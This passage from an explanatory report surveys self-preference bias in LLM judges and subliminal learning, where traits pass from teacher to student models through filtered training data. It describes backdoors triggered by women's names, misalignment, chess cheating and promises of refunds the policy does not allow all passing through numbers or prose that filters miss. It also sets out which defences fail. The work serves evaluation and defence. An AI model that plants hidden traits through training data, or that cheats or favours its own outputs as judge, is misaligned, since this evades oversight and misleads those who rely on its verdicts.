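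### Deserved and undeserved preference

Suppose the company has model A judge its own answers against B's on 100 questions. Experts have already decided which answer to each question is better.

| | Judge picks A's answer | Judge picks B's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is better | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| B's answer is better | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge picks its own answer in 84 of 100 comparisons, 4 more than the 80 in which that answer was better. Comparing the 84 with an even split would therefore overstate the bias. The judge picks the better answer in 88 of the comparisons.

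Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this excess into unearned credit and unrecognised merit:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d).

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and d is how often it picks its own answer when it is better. In the example, the bias is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. The two terms can cancel, so a judge that often wrongly favours itself may show no bias overall. The part that matters for self-preference is unearned credit, which depends on u.

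Even a u of 40 percent isn't proof of favouritism. Model A probably also finds it hard to judge the questions it answered badly, and a judge choosing at random would pick its own worse answer half the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) includes one set of results in which eleven judges favoured their own objectively worse answers between 39.6 and 67.6 percent of the time, a range that includes the 50 percent expected from random choice.

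As a control, Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's worse answer with another model's answer to the same question. They chose substitutes that also deserved to lose to the same rival, and measured how often the judge picked them. If the judge in the example picks them 35 percent of the time, only 5 of the 40 percentage points can be due to authorship.

This control needs a reliable verdict on which answer is better. Ansari and colleagues had none for their medical questions, so they measured their gap of 1.22 positions against the other judges' rankings of the same answer. The comparison cancels out the answer's quality but not the preferences that the judge and the author share because they are the same model. A model that favours a certain drug will recommend it and give high rankings to answers that recommend it, and those rankings may be correct.

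The gap is also slightly larger than the distance each judge promotes itself. In a ranking without ties, a judge that moves its own answer up pushes other answers down. If all eight judges do this equally, this downward push accounts for an eighth of the gap, or about 0.15 positions.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What the judge responds to | Which other answers would benefit |
|---|---|---|
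| Recognition | Signs that it wrote the answer | Answers it mistakes for its own |
| Familiarity | Text it finds predictable | Any predictable text, whoever wrote it |
| Shared errors | Claims it already believes | Answers that make the same mistakes |
| General taste | Features common to model-written text | Answers by any model, compared with a person's |

The explanations call for different remedies. Putting answers into a house style might hide which model wrote them, but it does not correct a wrong refund deadline, and a judge that makes the same mistake about the deadline will still accept it.

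Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, first argued that models favour their own answers because they recognise them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of news summaries until each could pick out its own more than 90 percent of the time. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same relationship. The researchers also swapped the labels that said who had written each summary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred the summary labelled as their own on one of the two datasets, but showed no clear effect on the other, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

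St. Amand and colleagues came closer to a causal test when they trained models to claim another model's text. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's answers, it ranked them 1.14 positions higher as a judge. Qwen learned to claim answers by GPT-OSS 120B and then ranked them 0.33 positions higher. So a belief about authorship can create a preference, at least in a model trained to hold that belief, but this doesn't show that ordinary judges favour themselves for the same reason.

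A judge may favour its own model's answers because it scores predictable text higher, even if it does not recognise the answers as its own. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges scored low-perplexity texts higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them.

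The evidence that models favour model-written text in general comes from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a person's description and a model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, whereas people chose them 36 percent of the time. In the running example, models write all four answers, so a general preference for model-written text doesn't by itself favour any of them. It would matter if the company added answers written by its own staff.

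### Rechecking earlier measurements

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. It accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that those methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The 89.6 percent sounds more dramatic than it is, because the earlier measure counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as bias, including votes that a coin flip would have produced. The size of what remained is more informative, and it varied widely:

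| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

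The last row covers one of the datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary, which is the opposite of self-preference. However, another language model decided which summaries were inferior, and there were only 104 of them.

Larger judges tended to show more self-preference. On general knowledge, the difference rose steadily across five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Shared errors probably don't explain all of the remaining self-preference, because the results were similar, though less precise, when Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

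### The own-model premium

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the data from Laurito and colleagues to test whether each model especially favoured its own descriptions. The same five models wrote the descriptions and made the choices, so the results for products, papers and films each form a five-by-five table, with writers as rows and choosers as columns. Each cell gives the share of trials in which the chooser preferred the writing model's text to the human text.

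The own-model premium is the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. Each model is the writer in one own-model cell and four other cells, and the same is true of its role as chooser. A popular writer or an enthusiastic chooser therefore raises both averages equally, and the subtraction removes the effect. For products, the averages were 0.788 and 0.775, a premium of 0.013. The premium was −0.010 for papers, +0.054 for films and +0.019 for all three together.

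Żatuchin tested whether chance could produce a premium of 0.019 by recalculating it under all 120 ways of matching the five choosers with the five writers. If a model does not favour its own text, the true matching is no different from the rest. Seventeen of the 120 matchings gave a premium at least as large, so p = 17 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.14.

An analysis of the 21,828 individual trials puts the own-model effect 3.9 standard errors above zero, but this overstates the evidence because whole cells varied for reasons unrelated to authorship. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the cell in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, the share was 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70. The variance between cells was about four times what random differences between trials would produce, and more trials in the same cell would not reduce this excess. The films also had the noisiest cells and the largest premium, and they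 supplied more than half the trials.

The pooled test did not detect a premium, but it could easily have missed one smaller than 0.034. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a premium of that size and a 97 percent chance of detecting one of 0.05. The test was also limited to five models from 2024 or earlier, none of which had to choose between its own text and another model's.

A company that wants to run such a test should add models before it adds trials. Żatuchin estimates that five models with 200 trials per cell would detect a premium of 0.05 in 66 percent of experiments. Either increasing the trials to 3,000 per cell or using eight models with 200 trials per cell would raise that to 85 percent.

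### Length, perplexity and recognition compared

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference in judgements that should depend little on taste. Judges decided whether an answer met a single criterion, such as passing a particular software test, and a program supplied the correct verdict. The researchers divided the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly marked as met in its own answers by the average share for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

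On programming tasks, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9 percent for unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would inflate its ratio. But when Pombal and colleagues kept only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program.

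GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from the same developer as GPT-5, had a ratio of 6.0 for its own programs and 9.0 for GPT-5's. If it favoured programs because it had written them, the ratio would be higher for its own. The result could arise because the two models misread problems in the same way, or because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to see.

Pombal and colleagues then compared the ratio for different groups of answers:

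| Group of answers | Instruction following | Medical advice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the judge's own answers | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's own answers | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own answers that the judge claims | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own answers that the judge doesn't claim | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

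If familiarity alone explained the preference, the ratio should return to 1 when all the answers are about equally predictable. In programming it stayed at 1.48. But a quarter of all answers is a broad group, and the judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable in it. Length had a large effect in programming, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

Recognition separated the programming results most clearly, as judges showed self-preference only on answers they claimed as their own. This fits the account by Panickssery and colleagues, but it would also fit if judges claimed whichever answers looked best. A judge that wrongly believes a program works may both pass it and claim it for that reason. The perplexity and recognition rows cover only the nine open-weight judges, not GPT-5 or Claude.

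### Why the results conflict

The task accounts for some of the disagreement. Laurito and colleagues gave every writer the same facts about an item. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, who also found almost no self-preference on average, models only selected items from a fixed list. A medical answer or a program reflects far more of what its writer treats as correct. Żatuchin's reanalysis of a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues is consistent with this. It found an own-model premium of 0.148 when models answered questions from two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. A model's passage repeats what that model already treats as correct, so the experiment cannot separate a model's preference for its own text from its agreement with the content.

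Judges also differ in which answers they favour. Żatuchin cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. The average bias in such a group can be close to zero even if most of the judges are biased. The large effects found by Pombal, Ansari and their colleagues come mainly from newer and stronger models than those in Żatuchin's data.

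Self-preference also depends on the judging method. Pombal and colleagues found much more of it when judges compared two answers than when they checked one criterion at a time. Ansari and colleagues also had judges rank answers side by side, and the gap they found probably includes some justified disagreement.

One result is weak evidence against recognition as a cause of self-preference. The judges also ranked simulated consultations with patients, cut off after two, four, six or eight turns. The longer versions gave a judge more of its own writing to recognise, but self-preference stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear trend. I think the evidence overall is too weak to single out one cause. Shared beliefs fit the most results, and recognition seems to contribute in some judges.

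### Preference leakage

A judge that wrote none of the answers isn't necessarily independent. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge can favour a student model trained on data from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained students on the answers, and had the same three models judge the students against one another.

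The score measures how far a student's win rate under the related judge exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. Suppose a student of GPT-4o beats a student of Gemini in 60 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40 percent when Gemini judges. Its average is 50 percent, so the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20 percent.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the data generator and the judge can be related. The two may be the same model, one may inherit from the other through training, or both may belong to the same model family.

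| Relation between data generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures all come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with strong leakage. The score between students of GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, even when each teacher was also the judge.

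The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4 percent of the time. The students had evidently picked up features of their teachers that a judge could reward without recognising whose answer it was. When Li and colleagues mixed in data from other sources, the score fell in proportion, and they found no safe threshold.

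In the running example, model C's developer might have trained it on answers generated by the judge model. The judge could then favour C over B, even though neither comes from the judge's company. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for a customer to rule this out.

### Unrelated judges and panels

Using an unrelated judge is still the simplest remedy. The fall from 23.6 to 2.8 percent in the table suggests that even partial separation helps. But judges from the same model family as the writer remain a risk. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin reports that judges gave models from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own output.

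How replacing a biased judge affects accuracy depends on how good the alternatives are. In Pombal and colleagues' programming tests, GPT-5 was both the most biased judge and the most accurate, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

The company can keep a strong but biased judge by putting it on a panel, where the other judges can outvote it. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families. In programming, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On instruction following, the panel was at least as accurate as its members, but the reductions in self-preference were within the margin of error.

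Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to including accurate judges. Their regression doesn't support this, because it measures the average bias of the individual members, not the bias of the panel's vote. It also shows more self-preference in groups of more accurate judges.

A panel of judges can't remove a bias that all its members share. On criteria that every model had failed, the five judges agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they were wrongly passing some of the same answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more such judges would not correct this bias.

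### Rewriting and calibration

In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both answers into one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's summary. Li and colleagues found that removing differences in style lowered the preference leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent for student models taught by GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8 to 14.6 percent for those taught by Llama and Gemini.

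A test against human verdicts was less encouraging. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than wrongly favoured their rivals. The difference was 17.8 points without any remedy and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Telling the judge about the problem didn't help (18.3), but step-by-step reasoning helped slightly (15.6). Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3.

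These figures don't show how many correct verdicts are lost, because the difference between two error rates can shrink while both rates rise. A company that rewrites or recalibrates should therefore also count how many verdicts match those of its own staff before and after the change.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce a judge's self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some judges and increased it in others. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, switching Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default setting to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy on instruction following from 84 to 92 percent, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1.0 to 1.6.

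### Steering the judge's activations

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a judge's self-preference by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activations while it compared two summaries. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was better. The best vectors reversed 97 percent of the judge's undeserved votes for itself. Fine-tuning the judge on preferred verdicts reversed 49 percent, and a warning in the prompt reversed none.

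The same vectors also reversed many votes that had been right. Applied to the 100 comparisons at the start of this section, the published rates would have these effects:

| Change to the judge | Undeserved own wins corrected (of 8) | Correct verdicts reversed (of 88) | Correct verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning | 4 | 9 | 83 |
| Steering, vector from optimisation | 8 | 42 | 54 |
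| Steering, vector from averaged activations | 8 | 69 | 27 |

The calculation assumes that rates from a small model judging news summaries would apply to the company's judge, and that the four wrong votes for B's answers would not change. The result is so poor because most of this judge's votes for itself were deserved. Steering would help more with a judge that had many undeserved votes for itself and few deserved ones. It also requires access to the judge's activations, which the company doesn't have when another firm hosts the judge.

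## Traits that pass from one model to another through training data

Suppose the company in the running example wants to replace model A with a cheaper model of its own. It collects 50,000 of A's answers to train a small model. Staff know that A sometimes promises refunds that the policy doesn't allow, so they delete every answer that mentions a refund before training. The new model may still learn to promise such refunds from the remaining answers, through subliminal learning.

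### The owl experiment

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic experiment. The researchers give a language model a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) saying that it loves owls. This model, the teacher, then continues short lists of random-looking numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl prompt, then ask it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

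GPT-4.1 students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The control group is necessary because training on thousands of number lists can by itself change a model's answers about animals. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such shifts even when the teacher had no preference.

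Misalignment passed from teacher to student even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. It also passed through step-by-step solutions to maths problems, although the researchers kept only correct solutions with no visible sign of misalignment. Students of aligned teachers did not change.

Cloud and colleagues also looked for traces of the traits in the data by asking language models to classify it, showing models many examples at once, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits. The most telling evidence was that lists written by GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. This suggests that the lists contained patterns specific to one model rather than hidden references to animals that any model could learn. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1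 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model.

The effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues added a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning to a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They trained a teacher on digits, then took a student that started from the same random weights and trained it only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits without having seen any.

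### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student model begin with the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short derivation in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Suppose that training on owls moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on number prompts then change by about JΔ, where J, the Jacobian, records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student still has the original weights, so JΔ is also the gap that its training tries to close. If the loss is half the squared gap, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

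s = η JᵀJΔ.

Multiplying this step by Δ shows how far it points in the teacher's direction:

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves partly towards the teacher unless training on owls left the teacher's numbers unchanged. The student also acquires the preference for owls if the teacher's own move, Δ, was a small gradient step towards that preference. Δ is then the direction in which the preference grows fastest, so any small step with a positive component along Δ increases it.

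A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows why the student has to start out the same as the teacher. The model's number output is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training on owls raises the teacher's b by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. A student that learns to match this output raises a and b by 0.05 each and ends up with half of the teacher's added preference for owls. If the student's number output is a − b instead, it matches the 0.1 rise by raising a by 0.05 and lowering b by 0.05, so the same data reduces its preference for owls.

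The guarantee covers only the first step. Each later step starts from different weights and a different J, and a large move by the teacher can make the approximation fail. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, students first improved as their teachers moved further from the shared start, then got worse. The condition in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) covers a whole training run and requires the pushes towards the trait to add up to more than all the other disturbances combined. Nobody can check this condition before the run, because it depends on the path that training takes.

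The theorem also doesn't specify how much of the trait passes. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothes, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students learned to match the teacher's outputs for digits only. A narrow, fully connected network picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's confusion, and two small convolutional networks picked up practically none, although all three shared a starting point with their teachers. In the convolutional networks, the confusion had barely changed the outputs that the student was trained to match.

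### What carries the signal

Very small differences in the data can be enough to pass on a trait. Suppose 087 makes up 1.0 percent of the numbers an ordinary model writes and 1.2 percent of those the owl teacher writes. In 10,000 lists of ten numbers, 087 then appears about 1,200 times instead of 1,000. Nobody reading the lists would notice the extra 200, but chance alone would typically shift the count by only about 30.

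Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from MIT, explain how such differences add up. They score each training example by how much the owl prompt raises its probability:

score = log Pr(answer | question, owl prompt) − log Pr(answer | question).

The teacher wrote its answers under the owl prompt, so the scores tend to be positive. In the lecture's model, every example pushes the student slightly in some direction. If many examples push weakly but consistently towards loving owls, the student ends up behaving as if it had the owl prompt. This explains how the small pushes add up, but not why a number would be related to owls.

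Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that an animal's name and certain numbers are entangled. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but represents them with vectors of only a few thousand dimensions, so some unrelated tokens must share directions. Raising the probability of "owl" then also raises that of "087", and vice versa. They tested this without any training by telling Qwen2.5 7B that it loved a number. With the number 23, the model's preference for cats rose from 1 to 90 percent. Most teacher models that loved an animal also included the numbers entangled with it unusually often in their lists.

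Entanglement cannot be the whole explanation for the transfer. Zur and colleagues restricted a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to tokens with a probability above 5 percent, which should remove most entangled numbers, yet the student's preference for owls was still about 28 percent, down from 60 percent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found transfer needed neither the shortage of dimensions nor the occasional sampling of unlikely tokens.

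Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare places in a list where teachers with different preferences would continue differently. At most other places, the owl teacher writes what any copy of the model would have written, so the student learns nothing about owls there. The effect disappeared when they left these tokens out of training. This shows where the signal is but, again, not why a preference for owls changes those particular numbers.

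Hadley and Gultepe think the links are meaningless accidents of the weights. If so, adding random noise to the weights should create more of them and strengthen the transfer, whereas noise should obscure meaningful links, such as an association between cats and the number nine. They added the same noise to teacher and student, and the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The test isn't conclusive, since noise might also make a model easier to change by fine-tuning.

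The signal also takes different forms in different models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's lists, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, so the order of the numbers mattered. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models about six times as large. Shuffling the data may therefore remove most of the signal for one model and little for another.

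### LoRA and the dispute over robustness

Many of these experiments used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on for each chosen weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

W₀ is the original matrix, α sets the strength of the add-on, and B and A are two thin matrices. The rank r is the number of columns of B and rows of A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an add-on of rank 8 has about 65,000 numbers to train, while full fine-tuning changes all 16.8 million original weights.

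Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA fine-tuning. They trained student models on 10,000 number lists at different LoRA ranks. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and both transferred more weakly at lower and higher ranks. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

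The strength of the preference also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the test used the same prompt as the training. The rate fell to 12.9 percent with an empty prompt and 19.9 percent with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When Nief and colleagues switched the add-on off only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, the preference mostly vanished.

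Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a flaw in the comparison of ranks. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all of them, but low ranks need a much higher rate. Once Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning transferred it too, given enough data:

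| Trait and number of lists | Training method | Student's preference for the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, 25,800 | LoRA, rank 1 | 87% |
| Cats, 25,800 | Full fine-tuning | 3% |
| Cats, 10,000 | LoRA, rank 128 | 0% |
| Cats, 10,000 | LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | 78% |
| Owls, 250,000 | LoRA, rank 256 | 96% |
| Owls, 1 million | Full fine-tuning | 86% |

High-rank students acquired a weaker preference from 40 passes through the same 10,000 lists than from two passes through 25,800, so repeating lists did not make up for having fewer different ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights memorises the lists. More examples, a lower rank or a penalty makes memorising harder, so adopting the teacher's preference becomes the simpler way to fit the data.

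"Best" here meant the learning rate that produced the most transfer. A developer would normally choose the rate that makes the trained model best at predicting new data from the teacher. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank. The strongest results therefore show how much transfer is possible rather than how much is usual. The team's tests all used the same system prompt as the training, so they don't contradict the finding about prompts.

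Other evidence supports transfer without LoRA. Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and the simplest form of gradient descent. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave teachers a preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt, and the preference also transferred under full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues repeated that experiment, 10,000 lists were enough. Subliminal learning is therefore not just an artifact of LoRA, although a company that uses LoRA on a modest dataset has more reason to worry than one that fine-tunes all the weights.

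### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A favourite animal is a very simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complicated ones would pass, using recent Qwen models:

| Trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to ordinary requests | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
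| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | About 90,000 number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a man's name |
| Cheating in a chess game | 100,000 number lists | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The letter-counting student's training data contained no counting questions, because a filter had removed everything about letters or spelling. An earlier version of the experiment, with add-ons on more parts of the model, included a control student trained on the untouched model's answers to the same requests. Its accuracy stayed at 26.6 percent. In the chess experiment, students whose teachers had no tendency to cheat cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games.

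The French answers are an example of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The students learned both the behaviour and its trigger from lists that contained neither French nor names. The backdoor even worked for women's names that the teacher had not seen in training.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a student could learn something new. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, which no model could know from its earlier training. A student trained on word lists and ordinary answers explained 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. A simple linear formula explained 27 percent, so the student had learned a little more than the general trend.

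Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation of the effect in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that the student learns to imitate a single steering vector, which has much the same effect as the teacher's prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained such a vector directly on the prediction task. It did as well as the student on ordinary inputs, which were whole numbers, but on inputs halfway between whole numbers it explained only 11 percent of the variation, compared with 29 percent for the student. A single vector apparently can't explain everything that can pass from teacher to student, though it may explain traits such as a love of owls.

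The chess and prediction students, and the French-speaking ones in the table, had an advantage because they trained on the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. A list of numbers shows only the tokens the teacher sampled. Training on sampled tokens changes the student in roughly the same way on average, but with far more noise. The backdoor still passed to a student trained this way, but it took 4.5 million lists. In the prediction task, a student trained on sampled tokens learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values.

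All of these students were trained with LoRA, so the results don't settle the dispute about full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with full fine-tuning. Relative to controls, these students improved at counting letters about half as much as the LoRA students did. The backdoor did not pass to them at any learning rate, even though they matched the teacher's numbers as closely as the LoRA students did. More data might allow the backdoor to pass, as it did for cats.

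### Choosing a student with a different base model

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point, so an obvious defence is to train a student built on another developer's base model. This worked for Dubiński and colleagues, whose Nemotron student of a letter-counting Qwen teacher scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

Using a student from a different model family does not fully prevent a trait from passing. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on one million lists generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 percent.

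Tang and colleagues looked for such weak effects systematically. They trained thousands of small students with many different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
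| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

The median describes only students that had beaten every control, so typical transfer between different models was even smaller. Some of the strongest results came from Pythia students trained for so long that they had become worse at ordinary language. Transfer was usually small, but the largest gain between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

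Traits can pass between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, for example, the student writes the text and the teacher provides its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families. A student with the same base model as its teacher had no consistent advantage. A few hundred texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

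Traits also pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues showed this in their phantom transfer experiment, in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. The company's answers to customers resemble those answers more than lists of numbers.

### Filters, paraphrases and other defences

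In phantom transfer, a language model that had been told the preference checked every answer for even subtle hints of it, yet the preference still passed to the students. Later investigations found faint clues in the remaining answers. For a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues listed words such as "grace" and "reverence" and found at least one of them in about one answer in 200. A newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of the answers that contained such words and only 2 percent of the rest. Students trained on a fresh set of answers that it had filtered named Catholicism about half as often. A better filter is therefore useful for prose, but it can only remove clues that have a meaning.

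A text filter also misses whatever the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so a company that trains on probabilities has to filter those too. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the texts contained no animals, but the teacher still gave "bear" a higher probability than a normal model would. When they left 43 animal tokens out of the training signal, transfer dropped sharply, but some remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

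The evidence on paraphrasing is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe cite a result by Schrodi and colleagues in which paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal, but a March 2026 study found that traits could pass through faithful paraphrases. The choice of paraphraser also matters, because if the company used model A to paraphrase A's answers, the new text would still come from the model whose habit the company wants to avoid.

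Researchers also disagree about whether to constrain the student during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* proposes a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs that weakens as training proceeds. It reports less unwanted transfer, with most of the intended learning preserved. But the penalties that Feng and colleagues tested, most of them on the weights, made transfer stronger. Both results may be right, because the methods penalise different things at different times. A company would need to test a penalty on its own model to know whether it helps.

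Data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Syla and Li's score could do this if the company can name the trait and has access to the teacher's probabilities. The company would compare how likely each of A's answers is with and without a prompt to promise refunds freely, then discard the answers with the highest scores. Hadley and Gultepe tried something similar with gradients, the weight changes that the data would cause. For teachers with an added steering vector, they could detect that the average gradient pointed towards that vector. Model A's habit has no known vector to compare with, and removing the worst examples may not be enough when the signal consists of slight differences across thousands of examples.

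### Over ten generations

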